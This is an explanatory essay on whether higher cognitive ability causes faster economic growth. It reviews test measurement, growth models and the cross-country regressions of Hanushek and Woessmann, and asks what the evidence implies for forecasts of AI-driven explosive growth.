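# Does Higher Cognitive Ability Cause Faster Economic Growth, and What Does the Answer Imply for AI?

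## The question and the terms it needs

Whether higher cognitive ability makes economies grow faster is an open question in economics and psychology. Cognitive ability means skill at reasoning, learning and solving problems, as measured by tests, either in an individual or on average across a population. Countries whose people score higher on such tests tend to be richer. Econlib's blog post *Flynn Effect* (2004) cites a book that puts the correlation between average IQ and gross domestic product (GDP) across countries at 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The book treats the entire correlation as the effect of IQ on GDP.

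IQ scores rose by about three points a decade through most of the twentieth century, as *The Memory Paradox* (2025) recounts, before the trend reversed in some wealthy countries among people born after the mid-1970s. The rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, the political scientist who did most to document it. If ability drives growth, the richest economies should have sped up over those decades, but they did not. In *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), the Stanford economist Charles Jones shows that GDP per person in the United States grew at around 2 percent a year for nearly 150 years, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. Average growth was a little higher after 1929 than before, but it fell from 2.5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 to 1.8 percent over the next two decades.

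Rising skills may have contributed to growth even though its rate held steady. In an earlier paper, Charles Jones (2002) attributed 80 percent of recent US growth to rising education and a rising share of effort going into research. On that account, growth would have been slower without those increases.

### What the tests measure

An IQ score is a person's rank in a reference group, converted to a number. For example, Wisconsin high schools gave the Henmon–Nelson test from the 1930s to the 1960s. It had 90 verbal or quantitative questions and took half an hour. *Sources of Inequality at Birth* (2026) describes how the testers converted raw scores to IQs by centile rank, with the mean at 100; the results ran from 61 to 145. The usual IQ scale has a standard deviation of 15, so a student who scores higher than about 84 percent of the reference group gets 115. The scale has no natural zero,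 so a person with an IQ of 120 does not have 20 percent more ability than a person with an IQ of 100. For the same reason, an economist cannot use IQ data to measure "10 percent more ability" for a growth model.

Reference groups also go out of date. Publishers periodically give a revised test to a fresh sample and set that sample's average to 100, which is called re-norming. When the fresh sample also takes the old version, its average nearly always comes out above 100, and these comparisons revealed the Flynn effect. At a rise of three points a decade, today's average person scores 106 on a test with twenty-year-old norms and 100 on one with new norms. Re-norming therefore hides the rise from anyone who looks only at current scores.

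Most IQ tests combine several subtests. The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children has ten, including vocabulary, arithmetic and the ability to see what two things have in common. Children who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the rest. The general factor, or *g*, is the statistical factor behind that tendency, and psychologists use factor analysis to extract it from the correlations between subtests. It describes how people differ at a given time, but does not necessarily describe how generations differ. Flynn (2007) points out in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* that scores on subtests with similar correlations with *g* rose by very different amounts between generations.

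Comparing test scores across generations or countries requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same ability in the same way in both groups. Without it, a gap in scores may not reflect a gap in ability. Flynn mentions a scale of everyday coping skills that plainly failed this requirement. Recent children scored lower on daily living than children tested in 1984, but the scale still included items such as sewing or hemming clothes, so few people would conclude that the recent children were less able to cope.

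Economists who study growth mostly use achievement scores, which are results of international school tests in mathematics, science and reading. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann, the best-known users of these scores, combined twelve international tests from 1964 to 2003 into one measure of each country's cognitive skills in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012). The tests measure skill from any source, whether school, family or individual ability, and using them doesn't require assuming that a year of schooling in Peru teaches as much as a year in Japan. Their weakness is that the people who take them are students, and most of the workers who produced a country's growth in the 1960s had left school before its students were first tested.

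Studies do not always label the two kinds of score differently, so two studies that each report an effect of national IQ may rely on quite different tests. *Atheism and Cross-Country National Cognitive Skills* (2026), for example, puts achievement-based estimates on an IQ-type scale and calls them "IQ" for short, though it cautions that the underlying assessments are not psychometric intelligence tests. It also notes the continuing criticism of older "national IQ" datasets.

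### What counts as growth

Productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 400 loaves in 40 hours of labour has a productivity of ten loaves an hour. Suppose the owner adds 10 percent more labour and 10 percent more ovens, and output rises by 13 percent. The extra inputs account for 10 percentage points of that increase. The remaining 3 are growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. It includes the effects of new ideas, better organisation and anything the statisticians failed to count.

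In the United States, this remainder accounts for most of the growth in output per hour. Output per hour in private business grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, and Jones attributes 2.0 percentage points of that to total factor productivity and 0.3 to changes in the make-up of the workforce, including rising education. The 0.3 points may understate the role of skills, because the accounting measures schooling. Any gain in ability that schooling does not capture would be included in the remainder, as would any new technique that abler people invented.

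A level effect makes an economy richer once. A growth effect makes it grow faster permanently. Take an economy with an income of 100 that grows at 2 percent a year, and compare a one-time gain of 10 percent, spread over the first ten years, with a permanent rise in the growth rate to 3 percent:

| | Income after 10 years | Income after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 122 | 269 |
| Level effect: 10 percent, once | 134 | 296 |
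| Growth effect: 3 percent a year instead of 2 | 134 | 438 |

After a decade, the last two rows would be indistinguishable. This matters in practice because an economy can take a very long time to adjust to a level effect. Hanushek and Woessmann acknowledge that their growth equation fits both kinds of theory and that they generally cannot distinguish between them. A finding that high-scoring countries "grew faster" over forty years is compatible with either.

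The other distinction is between catch-up growth, which comes from adopting techniques that exist elsewhere, and frontier growth, which requires new ones. If a country starts with a quarter of US income and grows at 6 percent a year while the United States grows at 2 percent, it catches up in about 36 years. It then has little left to copy, so its growth should fall towards 2 percent. Real countries follow less regular paths. Japan grew rapidly for decades and reached 85 percent of US income per person in 1995, but had slipped back to about 75 percent by the time Jones wrote.

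The distinction could explain part of the opening puzzle, though only evidence can show whether it does. Skilled workers might help a poor country absorb foreign techniques without changing how fast the richest countries invent new ones. Test scores would then predict growth across countries, even though rising scores in the richest countries would not speed up their growth.

### Four relations behind one correlation

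The link between scores and wealth would look much the same under four different causal relations.

**Ability raises growth.** Abler workers may produce more per hour, learn new methods sooner and invent more of them. A natural experiment, an event that changes one factor for reasons unrelated to the outcome, could separate this explanation from the others. Suppose a government adds iodine to table salt, which protects children's developing brains against iodine deficiency, and incomes then rise most in the districts that had lacked iodine. Wealth could not explain the gain in ability, because the salt caused it. Migration offers a weaker test. In *IQ in the Production Function*, Jones and Schneider (2010) found that immigrants to the United States earn about 1 percent more for each additional point of average IQ in their home country, with or without an adjustment for education. (This is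 Garett Jones, not Charles Jones.) Immigrants all work under American institutions, so the institutions in their home countries cannot be setting their pay directly. But immigrants are not a random sample of their home populations, and a wage gap is at most evidence of a level effect, not of faster growth.

**Growth raises ability.** Economists call it reverse causality when the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Richer societies feed children better, keep them in school longer and give adults more demanding work. The World Economic Forum's *Can economic reasoning play a role in cognitive science?* (2022) reports estimates that changes in workplace tasks account for about a third of the rise in reasoning skills across generations. The clearest evidence would be higher scores in the generation after a windfall unrelated to anyone's ability, such as an oil discovery.

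**Each raises the other.** Econlib calls this possibility "a sort of virtuous circle". In this case, the iodine in the experiments above should raise incomes and the oil should raise scores. Such a circle need not produce runaway growth. If each 1 percent of extra income raises ability enough to add another half a percent to income, an initial gain of 1 percent builds up to 2 percent and stops there. The process would keep going only if each round were at least as large as the one before.

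**A third factor raises both.** Good schools and good institutions, meaning laws, courts and markets that reward work and investment, might produce both wealth and high scores. If so, the correlation should vanish among countries with the same institutions and schooling. Divided nations come close to showing that institutions can change scores. *Cognitive Ability and Tournament Entry* (2021) cites German figures in which West German military recruits averaged an IQ of 101 and East German recruits 95, with the eastern scores rising by 0.66 points a year after unification. At that pace the gap would close in about nine years. The study's own experiments found a substantial gap between North and South Korean participants on a test of abstract patterns. Neither case is conclusive. Unification brought East Germans money as well as new institutions, and the money may explain some of the rise in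 their scores.

All four relations can hold at once, and if they do, the useful question is how large each one is. Hanushek and Woessmann worry mainly about reverse causality and omitted differences in culture and institutions. They concede that country data alone can hardly identify a cause fully convincingly, because there are too few countries.

### The argument about AI

The same question now matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence because of the role ideas play in growth. In the talk *AI and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones explains that making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, whereas any number of workers can use one new idea. Ideas come from people, so in the long run living standards depend on how many people are looking for new ones. Economists express this as an idea production function, an equation relating the rate of new discoveries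 to research effort and the stock of past discoveries.

If AI systems can also search for ideas, the supply of searchers no longer depends on population. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the term "cognitive labour" for mental work done by people or AI systems. They observe that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. Once the AI total rivals the human total, the combined total will grow much faster, and they think a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is then likely. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. Davidson notes in a companion post that the world economy has grown by about 3 percent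 a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30 percent, it would double every two or three years.

In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. Cognitive labour drives growth, so much more of it means much faster growth.
2. AI will supply vast amounts of cognitive labour.
3. Growth will therefore explode.

The human evidence can help test the first premise but is of little use for the second, which depends on computing power and on how good the systems become. The first premise covers both more minds and better minds. Rising IQ scores are relevant to better minds, provided the scores reflect real ability. Growth in the number of researchers is relevant to more minds, but its effect is puzzling. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that research effort rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant.

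Even if the first premise is well supported, the conclusion does not follow from it alone, because growth needs inputs other than thought. How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is near zero, the scarcest input limits output, just as a thousand left shoes and ten right shoes make only ten pairs. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such scarce inputs "weak links". He thinks automating intelligence could well speed up growth, but expects weak links to delay the large gains. He points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes him observing that electricity, antibiotics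 and the internet did not change the long-run US growth rate, although many such inventions also made research more productive.

The historical changes also differ in scale from what AI might bring. At three IQ points a decade, the Flynn effect adds up to 15 points over fifty years, or one standard deviation. The number of researchers grew by a factor of 20 over ninety years. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches the human total.

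## What growth theory predicts when ability rises

Because IQ has no natural zero, growth models need another unit for ability. One option is effective ability, written *q*, which measures how much workers get done. If *q* rises by 10 percent, 100 workers do the work that 110 did before. Such a rise makes a country richer in all the main growth models, but the models differ in how much richer it becomes and in whether growth stays faster. The worked example is a one-time 10 percent rise in *q* in an economy whose technology has been improving by 2 percent a year.

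### Ability as an input to production

Robert Solow's 1956 growth model makes output depend on capital, labour and technology. With ability added, it reads:

Y = K^α × (A × q × L)^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, roughly one third. People save a fixed fraction of output, and their savings fund new capital. Technology improves at a rate set outside the model.

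When *q* rises by 10 percent, output immediately rises by 6.6 percent (1.1 to the power of two thirds). The initial rise is smaller than 10 percent because the more able workers still share the old stock of machines. Higher output then leads to more saving and more machines, until output per worker is 10 percent above its old path. After that, it grows at 2 percent, as before.

Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, added human capital H, the skill that people build up through schooling:

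Y = K^α × H^η × (A × q × L)^(1−α−η)

Here η is human capital's share of income, which they also put at about a third. (This Romer is David Romer, not Paul Romer, whose model is described below.) The eventual gain is still 10 percent, but the immediate gain is only 3.2 percent, because both schooling and machinery take time to catch up. In Mankiw and colleagues' calibration, an economy covers half the distance to its new path in about 35 years, compared with 17 in the version without human capital. A pure level effect can therefore keep measured growth above normal for a generation or more.

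Using IQ data in such a model requires converting points into output, which Garett Jones does through wages in *IQ in the Ramsey Model* (2005). He multiplies output by e^(γ × IQ), where γ is the proportional wage gain from one more IQ point. Once capital has adjusted, each point raises output per worker by γ/(1−α). If γ is 1 percent, about the figure Jones and Schneider found for immigrants' home-country IQ, the long-run gain is 1.5 percent per point, and a 10 percent rise in *q* corresponds to roughly six points. The result is sensitive to α. Moving a country from the bottom tenth of the world IQ distribution to the top tenth raises living standards by 75 to 350 percent, depending on the role he gives to capital. Using individual wages avoids mistaking a nation's wealth for an effect of its IQ, but it also omits any contribution abler people make to technology.

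### Ability as the speed of adoption

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, thought that models of this kind put skill in the wrong place. Education helps a little with routine work such as running a power saw, they argued, but helps most where people must follow and judge new techniques. Their evidence was that better-educated American farmers took up innovations sooner. They conceded that some of this correlation could be spurious, since progressive and prosperous families tend to raise farmers who are both educated and progressive. Their equation is:

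dA/dt = Φ(h) × (T − A)

A is now the technology a country uses, and dA/dt is its yearly increase. T is the best technology known anywhere, which improves at a given rate g. h is the education of the people in a position to innovate, and Φ(h) is the fraction of the gap between A and T that they close each year. Applying the equation to ability requires the further assumption that Φ rises in proportion to *q*.

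Dividing both sides by A gives the country's growth rate, Φ × (T − A)/A. In the long run this must equal the frontier's growth rate, g, however able the country's people are. A country that grows faster than the frontier narrows the gap, which leaves it less to adopt and slows its growth. The relative gap, (T − A)/A, settles at g/Φ.

A country with half the frontier's technology has a gap as large as its own technology, so with g at 2 percent, Φ must also be 2 percent for the country to keep pace. A 10 percent rise in ability raises both Φ and growth to 2.2 percent. Growth then drifts back to 2 percent as the country moves from 50 to 52.4 percent of the frontier, a gain of 4.8 percent. A country that starts at 90 percent of the frontier gains only 0.9 percent, and one at the frontier gains nothing. The gain also depends on g. If the frontier stood still, any country with some adoption capacity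 would eventually catch up completely, and extra ability would only make it catch up sooner.

### Ability as research effort

Neither model explains what moves the frontier. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, made that the output of a research sector:

dA/dt = δ × H × A

In Romer's model, researchers produce new designs at a rate of δ × H × A, where δ is a constant for how productive research is, H is the human capital of everyone engaged in research, and A is the number of designs invented so far. The rate depends on A because researchers build on earlier designs. In Romer's example, an engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer of a century ago, who had fewer designs to learn from. Dividing by A shows that the number of designs grows at a rate of δ × H.

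If a fixed share of people do research, a 10 percent rise in ability raises the stock of human capital, H, by 10 percent and permanently raises growth from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. The economy is then about 10 percent larger after fifty years than it would have been, and 22 percent larger after a century. The effect is greater when the market sets the research share, because a larger fraction of human capital goes into research as the stock grows. If capital, labour and human capital each earn a third of income, the discount rate is 2 percent and utility takes the standard logarithmic form, the formula gives growth of about 2.3 percent.

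All of this depends on the A on the right-hand side having an exponent of exactly one. Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model." He chose that exponent partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

### When ideas get harder to find

Charles Jones thought the history of the industrialised countries did contain such evidence. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that their growth records contradict the prediction that a larger research effort means faster growth, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model. Economists call it semi-endogenous: research produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on things the model takes as given, mainly population growth. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes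 the idea production function as:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

R is research effort, here the number of researchers times their ability. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery if λ is 1, but raises it by less if λ is below 1, because some of the extra work repeats what others are doing. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the US economy if λ is 1, so each time technology doubles, the next 1 percent improvement takes eight times as much research.

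For technology to grow steadily at 2 percent a year under these values, research effort has to grow by 6 percent a year. If ability also rises by 10 percent, growth first increases to 2.2 percent, as in Romer's model. But the extra discoveries use up the easier ideas sooner, so growth falls back towards 2 percent. By the time it returns to 2 percent, A^3 is 10 percent higher than it would have been, so technology is 3.2 percent higher. By Jones's half-life formula, half of the extra growth is gone after about 11 years. Higher ability among production workers would raise output per worker by another 10 percent, for a total gain of about 14 percent.

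The table shows how far a single 10 percent rise in ability puts an economy ahead of its old path. The last three rows cover only technology.

| Model | After 10 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solow | 7.7% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Nelson and Phelps, country at half the frontier | 1.6% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Romer, fixed research share | 2.0% | 10.5% | no limit |
| Semi-endogenous, β = 3 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 3.2% |

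After ten years the bottom three rows lie within half a percentage point of one another, a difference too small to detect in national accounts. The semi-endogenous row depends heavily on β, which Jones puts at only 0.2 for computer chips. If β were that low across the whole economy, the eventual gain would be about 61 percent, and half of the extra growth would remain after 160 years. Romer's model would then be right for practical purposes.

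### A rise that continues

The Flynn effect took several generations, so the more relevant case is one where ability keeps growing, say by 0.3 percent a year for fifty years.

In the semi-endogenous model, technology can grow at a constant rate only if R^λ / A^β is constant, which means the top and the bottom must grow equally fast. So λ times the growth of research effort equals β times the growth of technology. If the number of researchers grows at rate n and their ability at rate x, then:

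long-run growth of A = λ × (n + x) / β

With n at 6 percent, β at 3 and λ at 1, ability growth of 0.3 percent a year raises technology growth from 2.0 to 2.1 percent. Technology growth takes a couple of decades to get close to the new rate, then stays there for as long as ability keeps rising. It does not keep accelerating, because the steady rise in ability offsets only part of the steady rise in research difficulty. Growth would keep accelerating only if ability rose at an ever faster pace. When ability stops rising, technology growth falls back to 2.0 percent, but the level of technology stays about 5 percent higher than it would have been. Abler production workers add another 0.3 percentage points to output growth, but only while ability is rising, apart from some further growth afterward as capital catches up.

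In Romer's model, by contrast, the growth rate follows the level of ability, so it climbs throughout the fifty years to 2.3 percent and stays there after ability stops rising. In Nelson and Phelps's model, a country at half the frontier level gains a little over 0.1 percentage points of annual growth, and this gain shrinks as the country approaches the frontier.

American schooling is an example of a long rise that ended. Jones notes that educational attainment rose by slightly under a year per decade through the twentieth century, and that a year of schooling raises a worker's output by perhaps 5 to 7 percent. Rising attainment therefore contributed about 0.5 points of the 2 percent annual growth in income per person. Attainment has been roughly flat for cohorts since the 1990s, so that contribution should disappear. The share of people doing research and the allocation of talent cannot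 keep improving forever either. In his rough accounting, that would leave only population growth, which contributes 0.3 percent a year.

A 1988 model by Robert Lucas allows ability to rise indefinitely by assuming that people learn in proportion to what they already know. Jones points out that if this were true and your parents had twice as much human capital as mine, you would learn twice as much per hour of school as I do. He finds essentially no evidence for that. If learning rises less than proportionally with existing knowledge, a given amount of schooling leads to a fixed level of skill. Better researchers can therefore substitute for more researchers for a while, but probably not indefinitely.

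### Linked tasks, and who gets abler

So far *q* has been a single number that simply scales up labour. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, dropped that assumption. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. In his model a product needs n tasks, and a mistake in any of them spoils it:

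y = k^α × (q1 × q2 × … × qn) × n × B

Here y is a firm's expected output, k is its capital, and B is output per worker when the firm has one unit of capital and nobody makes a mistake. Each worker's skill (q1 for the first worker, and so on) is now a fraction between 0 and 1, the share of the product's value that remains after that worker's task. Two mediocre cooks cannot replace one good cook, because the formula multiplies workers' skills rather than adding them.

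If a product takes ten tasks and every worker has a skill of 0.90, the product keeps 35 percent of its full value. At 0.99 it keeps 90 percent, so a 10 percent rise in skill multiplies output by 2.6. Capital widens the difference because firms profit more from giving expensive machines to workers who seldom waste them. If capital is available at a constant price, output rises with skill to the power n/(1−α), which is 15 here, and the same 10 percent rise multiplies output by more than four. Small differences in skill could therefore accompany very large differences in income. But skill cannot exceed 1, so even a large gain raises the level of output and not its long-run growth rate.

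Because workers' skills multiply, firms also tend to group workers of similar skill. If two workers have skill 0.9 and two have 0.5, and each firm has two tasks, pairing workers of equal skill yields a total output of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while mixed pairs yield 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Firms that already have good workers gain the most from another one, so they outbid the rest. Kremer lists facts that fit this pattern, such as secretaries earning more at major law firms than at local ones, but grants that each may have other causes. If employers cannot see skill clearly, the sorting is imperfect, and each worker's output then depends on the average ability of the country's workers as well as on their own.

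In production chains, the weakest worker can matter most. Raising one worker from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the whole product by 20 percent, while raising another from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 11 percent. In research, the strongest worker may matter most, because everyone can use the best idea instead of the second best. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines both effects in one model. In that model, output depends on the weakest link because inputs are complementary, and on the most productive firms and sectors because consumers readily switch between finished goods.

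Averages can hide this difference. Jones estimates that only one or two people in a thousand worldwide do research. On a normal IQ curve, about the same share (1.35 in a thousand) scores above 145. If everyone gains 3 points, the share above 145 nearly doubles. If the average rises by 3 points but the standard deviation shrinks from 15 to 14, because most of the gain went to people at the bottom, the share above 145 does not change. Researchers are not simply the top scorers, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a programme against childhood malnutrition could raise a country's output without adding to its supply of inventors.

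### What the data should show

If ability is only an input to production, workers with higher ability should earn more and countries with higher average ability should be richer, but growth should be unusually fast only while ability is rising and for some decades afterward.

Nelson and Phelps's model predicts that higher ability goes with faster growth in countries far behind the technological frontier, and that this link shrinks to zero among the leaders. It also predicts a higher return to ability in periods and industries where techniques change quickly. A regression that assumes ability has the same effect everywhere would average over these differences. Nelson and Phelps warned that putting an education index straight into the production function could be a "gross misspecification".

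The O-ring model predicts that if workers are well sorted by skill, wages will rise steeply with skill within countries as well as between them. If wages rise only gently within countries while national incomes differ enormously, then either sorting is poor and a country's average skill affects everyone's pay, or something other than skill separates rich countries from poor ones.

Romer's model implies that frontier growth should have sped up as researchers became more numerous and more able. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, turned this into a general test. If a permanent change in some factor permanently changes growth, then a strong trend in that factor should produce a trend in growth. US growth shows no large persistent change, so either the factors have no trend, their trends happen to cancel out, or the model is wrong. Jones concluded that the evidence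 against the research-based models was particularly strong.

The semi-endogenous model fits a steady growth rate, but it is hard to test with ability data. It predicts steady growth while scores rise, which is also what we would see if ability had no effect on research. The predictions differ only once scores stop rising, when growth should slow if ability had been contributing. Even then, the expected slowdown is small. In the example of a 0.3 percent annual rise, it is about 0.4 percentage points, including the effect through production workers, whereas average US growth fell by 0.7 points between the postwar boom and the two decades after 1973. Comparing countries does not help much in measuring the effect on research, because ideas cross borders. As Jones remarks, nobody believes that Luxembourg grows only because of what its own researchers invent.

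## Comparisons between countries

Comparing countries can test whether cognitive ability helps people produce goods and adopt techniques, because both happen within a particular country, whereas new ideas cross borders. Hanushek and Woessmann make such comparisons using school achievement tests, while Garett Jones and the psychologist Joel Schneider use national average IQs. The two kinds of data have different weaknesses, so their results need to be considered separately.

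### One scale for twelve tests

The twelve tests behind Hanushek and Woessmann's measure differed in their questions, scoring and participating countries. Early organisers reported the percentage of correct answers, while later ones weighted questions by difficulty. To compare the results, Hanushek and Woessmann needed to know how hard each test was and how large a difference in ability a given gap in scores represented.

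They used the United States to link scores from different tests, because it took part in every test and has also run a national assessment since about 1970 that compares its students' performance across years. They used those comparisons to place American students' scores on each older test relative to PISA 2000, a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. To set the size of the gaps between countries, they chose thirteen OECD countries with stable school systems and assumed that the spread of these countries' average scores had always been the same as in 2000.

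Suppose the thirteen averages have a standard deviation of 4 questions on an old test and 20 points on PISA. Each question then equals 5 points on the common scale, so a country that beat the United States by six questions scores 30 points above it. OECD students average 500 on this scale, with a standard deviation of 100.

Each country then gets a single score, the average of all its mathematics and science results from 1964 to 2003. This treats a country's skills as fixed for forty years. Hanushek and Woessmann defend this by noting that 73 percent of the variation in 693 test results lies between countries. The remaining 27 percent includes real changes over time and noise. Different tests also rank countries similarly. PISA uses practical problems and TIMSS follows school curricula, but their results correlated at 0.87 in mathematics and 0.97 in science across the 19 countries that took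 both in 2003.

### Scores and growth in fifty countries

The main regression relates growth in GDP per person from 1960 to 2000 across 50 countries to test scores, income in 1960 and years of schooling in 1960. Including the scores raises the share of the variation in growth it accounts for from a quarter to nearly three quarters, and years of schooling no longer make a detectable difference. Countries whose students scored one standard deviation higher grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. One standard deviation is large, about the gap between Mexico and the rest of the OECD.

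Latin America and Asia show where this result comes from. In 1960 the Latin American countries in the sample had more than twice the income of the Asian ones ($4,152 per person against $1,891) and slightly more schooling. Over the next forty years the Latin American countries grew by 1.8 percent a year and the Asian countries by 4.5 percent. The Asian countries averaged 480 on the tests and the Latin American ones 388. At 2 percentage points of growth per standard deviation, the score gap accounts for 1.8 of the 2.7 percentage points separating the two growth rates, and Asia's lower starting income accounts for most of the rest.

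When Hanushek and Woessmann average the countries into eight world regions, scores and starting income account for 98.5 percent of the variation in regional growth. This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only eight points and averaging removes much of the variation that scores don't explain. The figure for sub-Saharan Africa comes from Ghana, South Africa and Zimbabwe, although income data exist for 40 countries in the region.

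The estimate per standard deviation stays positive but changes a good deal with the sample and the controls:

| Version | Extra growth (points a year) | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Main regression | 2.0 | 50 |
| Comparing only within world regions | 1.7 | 50 |
| Controlling for trade openness and property rights | 1.3 | 47 |
| Without East Asia | 1.3 | 40 |
| Richer half of countries in 1960 | 1.3 | 25 |
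| Poorer half of countries in 1960 | 2.3 | 25 |
| Scores from before 1985, growth 1980–2000 | 3.8 | 25 |

A few East Asian economies combined high test scores with exceptional growth. Francisco Ramirez and colleagues argued in 2006 that four of them, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, distorted estimates of the link between scores and growth. When they excluded those four, the link was weaker but still present, according to a summary by the Fordham Institute, an American education think tank. Hanushek took this finding as support for his position.

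The drop after controlling for institutions is harder to interpret. Hanushek and Woessmann treat 1.3 as a lower bound because skilled populations may build better institutions, in which case the control removes part of the effect of skill. But good institutions may also produce good schools. If so, the regression should control for institutions, and even 1.3 could be too high because an index of property rights measures them only roughly.

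The gap between poorer and richer countries fits Nelson and Phelps's idea that skill helps countries adopt techniques. Hanushek and Woessmann also measured the share of each country's students who scored above 400 points, which they call basic literacy, and the share who scored above 600. A share of students with basic literacy that is ten percentage points higher is associated with 0.3 percentage points more annual growth, and the same increase in the share of top performers is associated with 1.3 points more. Raising the share of top performers that much is far harder, since only 5 percent of students in the typical country score above 600. Top performers mattered more in countries that started out poor, which also fits Nelson and Phelps's idea because it suggests that these students helped with copying as well as inventing.

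### Three attempts to isolate the cause

None of this rules out reverse causality or a common cause, so Hanushek and Woessmann added three tests that each exclude some alternative explanations.

The first method uses instruments. An instrument is something that affects test scores but has no other connection with growth, so any growth associated with it must come through the scores. The instruments were the share of Catholics in the population in 1900 and several features of school systems, namely external leaving exams, private schools, central control of teaching, and teachers' pay relative to average income. The Church opposed state schooling in 1900, so heavily Catholic countries built up private schools, and competition from private schools appears to raise scores. The regression holds the Catholic share in 1970 constant in case religion itself affects growth. The estimates range from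 1.7 to 3.9 percentage points of growth per standard deviation of test scores.

The weakest assumption behind these estimates is that the instruments are connected with growth only through skills. A government that can run a reliable national exam may also run reliable courts, and exams would then predict growth even if skills had no effect on it. Controlling for trade openness and property rights lowers two of the estimates to 1.1 and 1.3. The samples are also small. With leaving exams as the only instrument, the 95 percent confidence interval is −3.9 to 19.9. Most of the other estimates use years of schooling in 1960 as a second instrument, which requires that schooling affect growth only through test scores. However, Hanushek and Woessmann report similar results without this second instrument in three cases.

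The second test uses the 2000 US census to compare immigrants who went to school in their home country with immigrants from the same country who arrived before school age and went to school in America. If a country's test scores reflect what its schools teach, they should help predict earnings for the first group but not the second. Hanushek and Woessmann found this pattern. Among 258,977 immigrants educated in their home country, earnings were about 16 percent higher for each standard deviation in that country's score. Earnings were essentially unrelated to the score among the 50,597 educated in the United States. Comparing the two groups within each country of origin puts the effect at 14 percent, and at 16 percent for the twelve countries where English is a main or official language.

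This is the most convincing of the three tests. Everyone in it works under American institutions, and family culture shared by both groups cannot explain why only one of them benefits. The test assumes that people who migrate as adults differ from people who migrate as small children in the same way for every country of origin. That assumption would be wrong if high-scoring countries mainly sent engineers while low-scoring countries mainly sent adults joining relatives. Hanushek and Woessmann also say that the earnings figures do not translate easily into national growth, partly because wages leave out benefits to other people.

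The third test follows countries over time, which removes the influence of anything about a country that does not change. For 15 OECD countries, Hanushek and Woessmann estimated whether test scores were rising or falling and whether growth sped up or slowed down between 1975 and 2000. Scores rose quickly in Canada, Finland and the Netherlands, and fell in Germany, Italy and Norway. Every country was either above the median on both trends or below it on both. The trend in scores accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the trend in growth. (Rindermann and Becker later tried a similar comparison with rising IQ scores.)

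For most of the period, however, most workers had left school before the measured changes in scores began. A 14-year-old tested in 1975, for example, was only 39 in 2000. The test therefore works only if students' scores were continuing a trend that had started decades earlier. One of Hanushek and Woessmann's own checks makes this doubtful. To show that growth had not driven the scores, they looked at score trends from 1999 to 2009 and found no significant relation to earlier growth. But those later trends had no significant relation to the earlier score trends either (the correlation was −0.30). If a country's trend in one period is a poor guide to its trend in the next, it is probably also a poor guide to its trend in the period before.

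### Scores first, growth later

In *The Cost of Ignorance Revisited*, Kyoto University education researchers Komatsu and Rappleye (2017) also object mainly to timing. Hanushek and Woessmann compared scores from 1964 to 2003 with growth from 1960 to 2000, but students need decades to become a large part of the workforce, so a causal effect should appear in later growth. When Komatsu and Rappleye kept the same countries and scores but used growth from 1995 to 2014, the share of variation in growth that the scores explained fell from 57 percent to 10 percent. They concluded that the original link was probably coincidence.

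Hanushek and Woessmann's 2012 paper contains a partial answer. When they used only scores from before 1985 to predict growth from 1980 to 2000, the estimate rose to 3.8. That version covers only 25 countries, but the scores almost entirely predate the growth. They also report that the basic result holds when they extend the growth data to 2009. Neither check covers the period that Komatsu and Rappleye used, and they complained in *TINA comes to European Education?* (2020) that nobody had responded to their analysis.

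Both findings can be right, since scores may have predicted growth well until 2000 and poorly afterwards. A low share of explained variation also does not prove that the effect is small, because growth over 19 years that include two major financial crises is noisier than growth over 40 years. The later result counts more against the view that higher scores permanently raise growth, since the link should then have persisted. If higher scores instead raise the level of income, the link should weaken as high-scoring countries approach their long-run incomes. But controlling for starting income should correct for some of that weakening, so even this view does not predict a link as weak as the one found.

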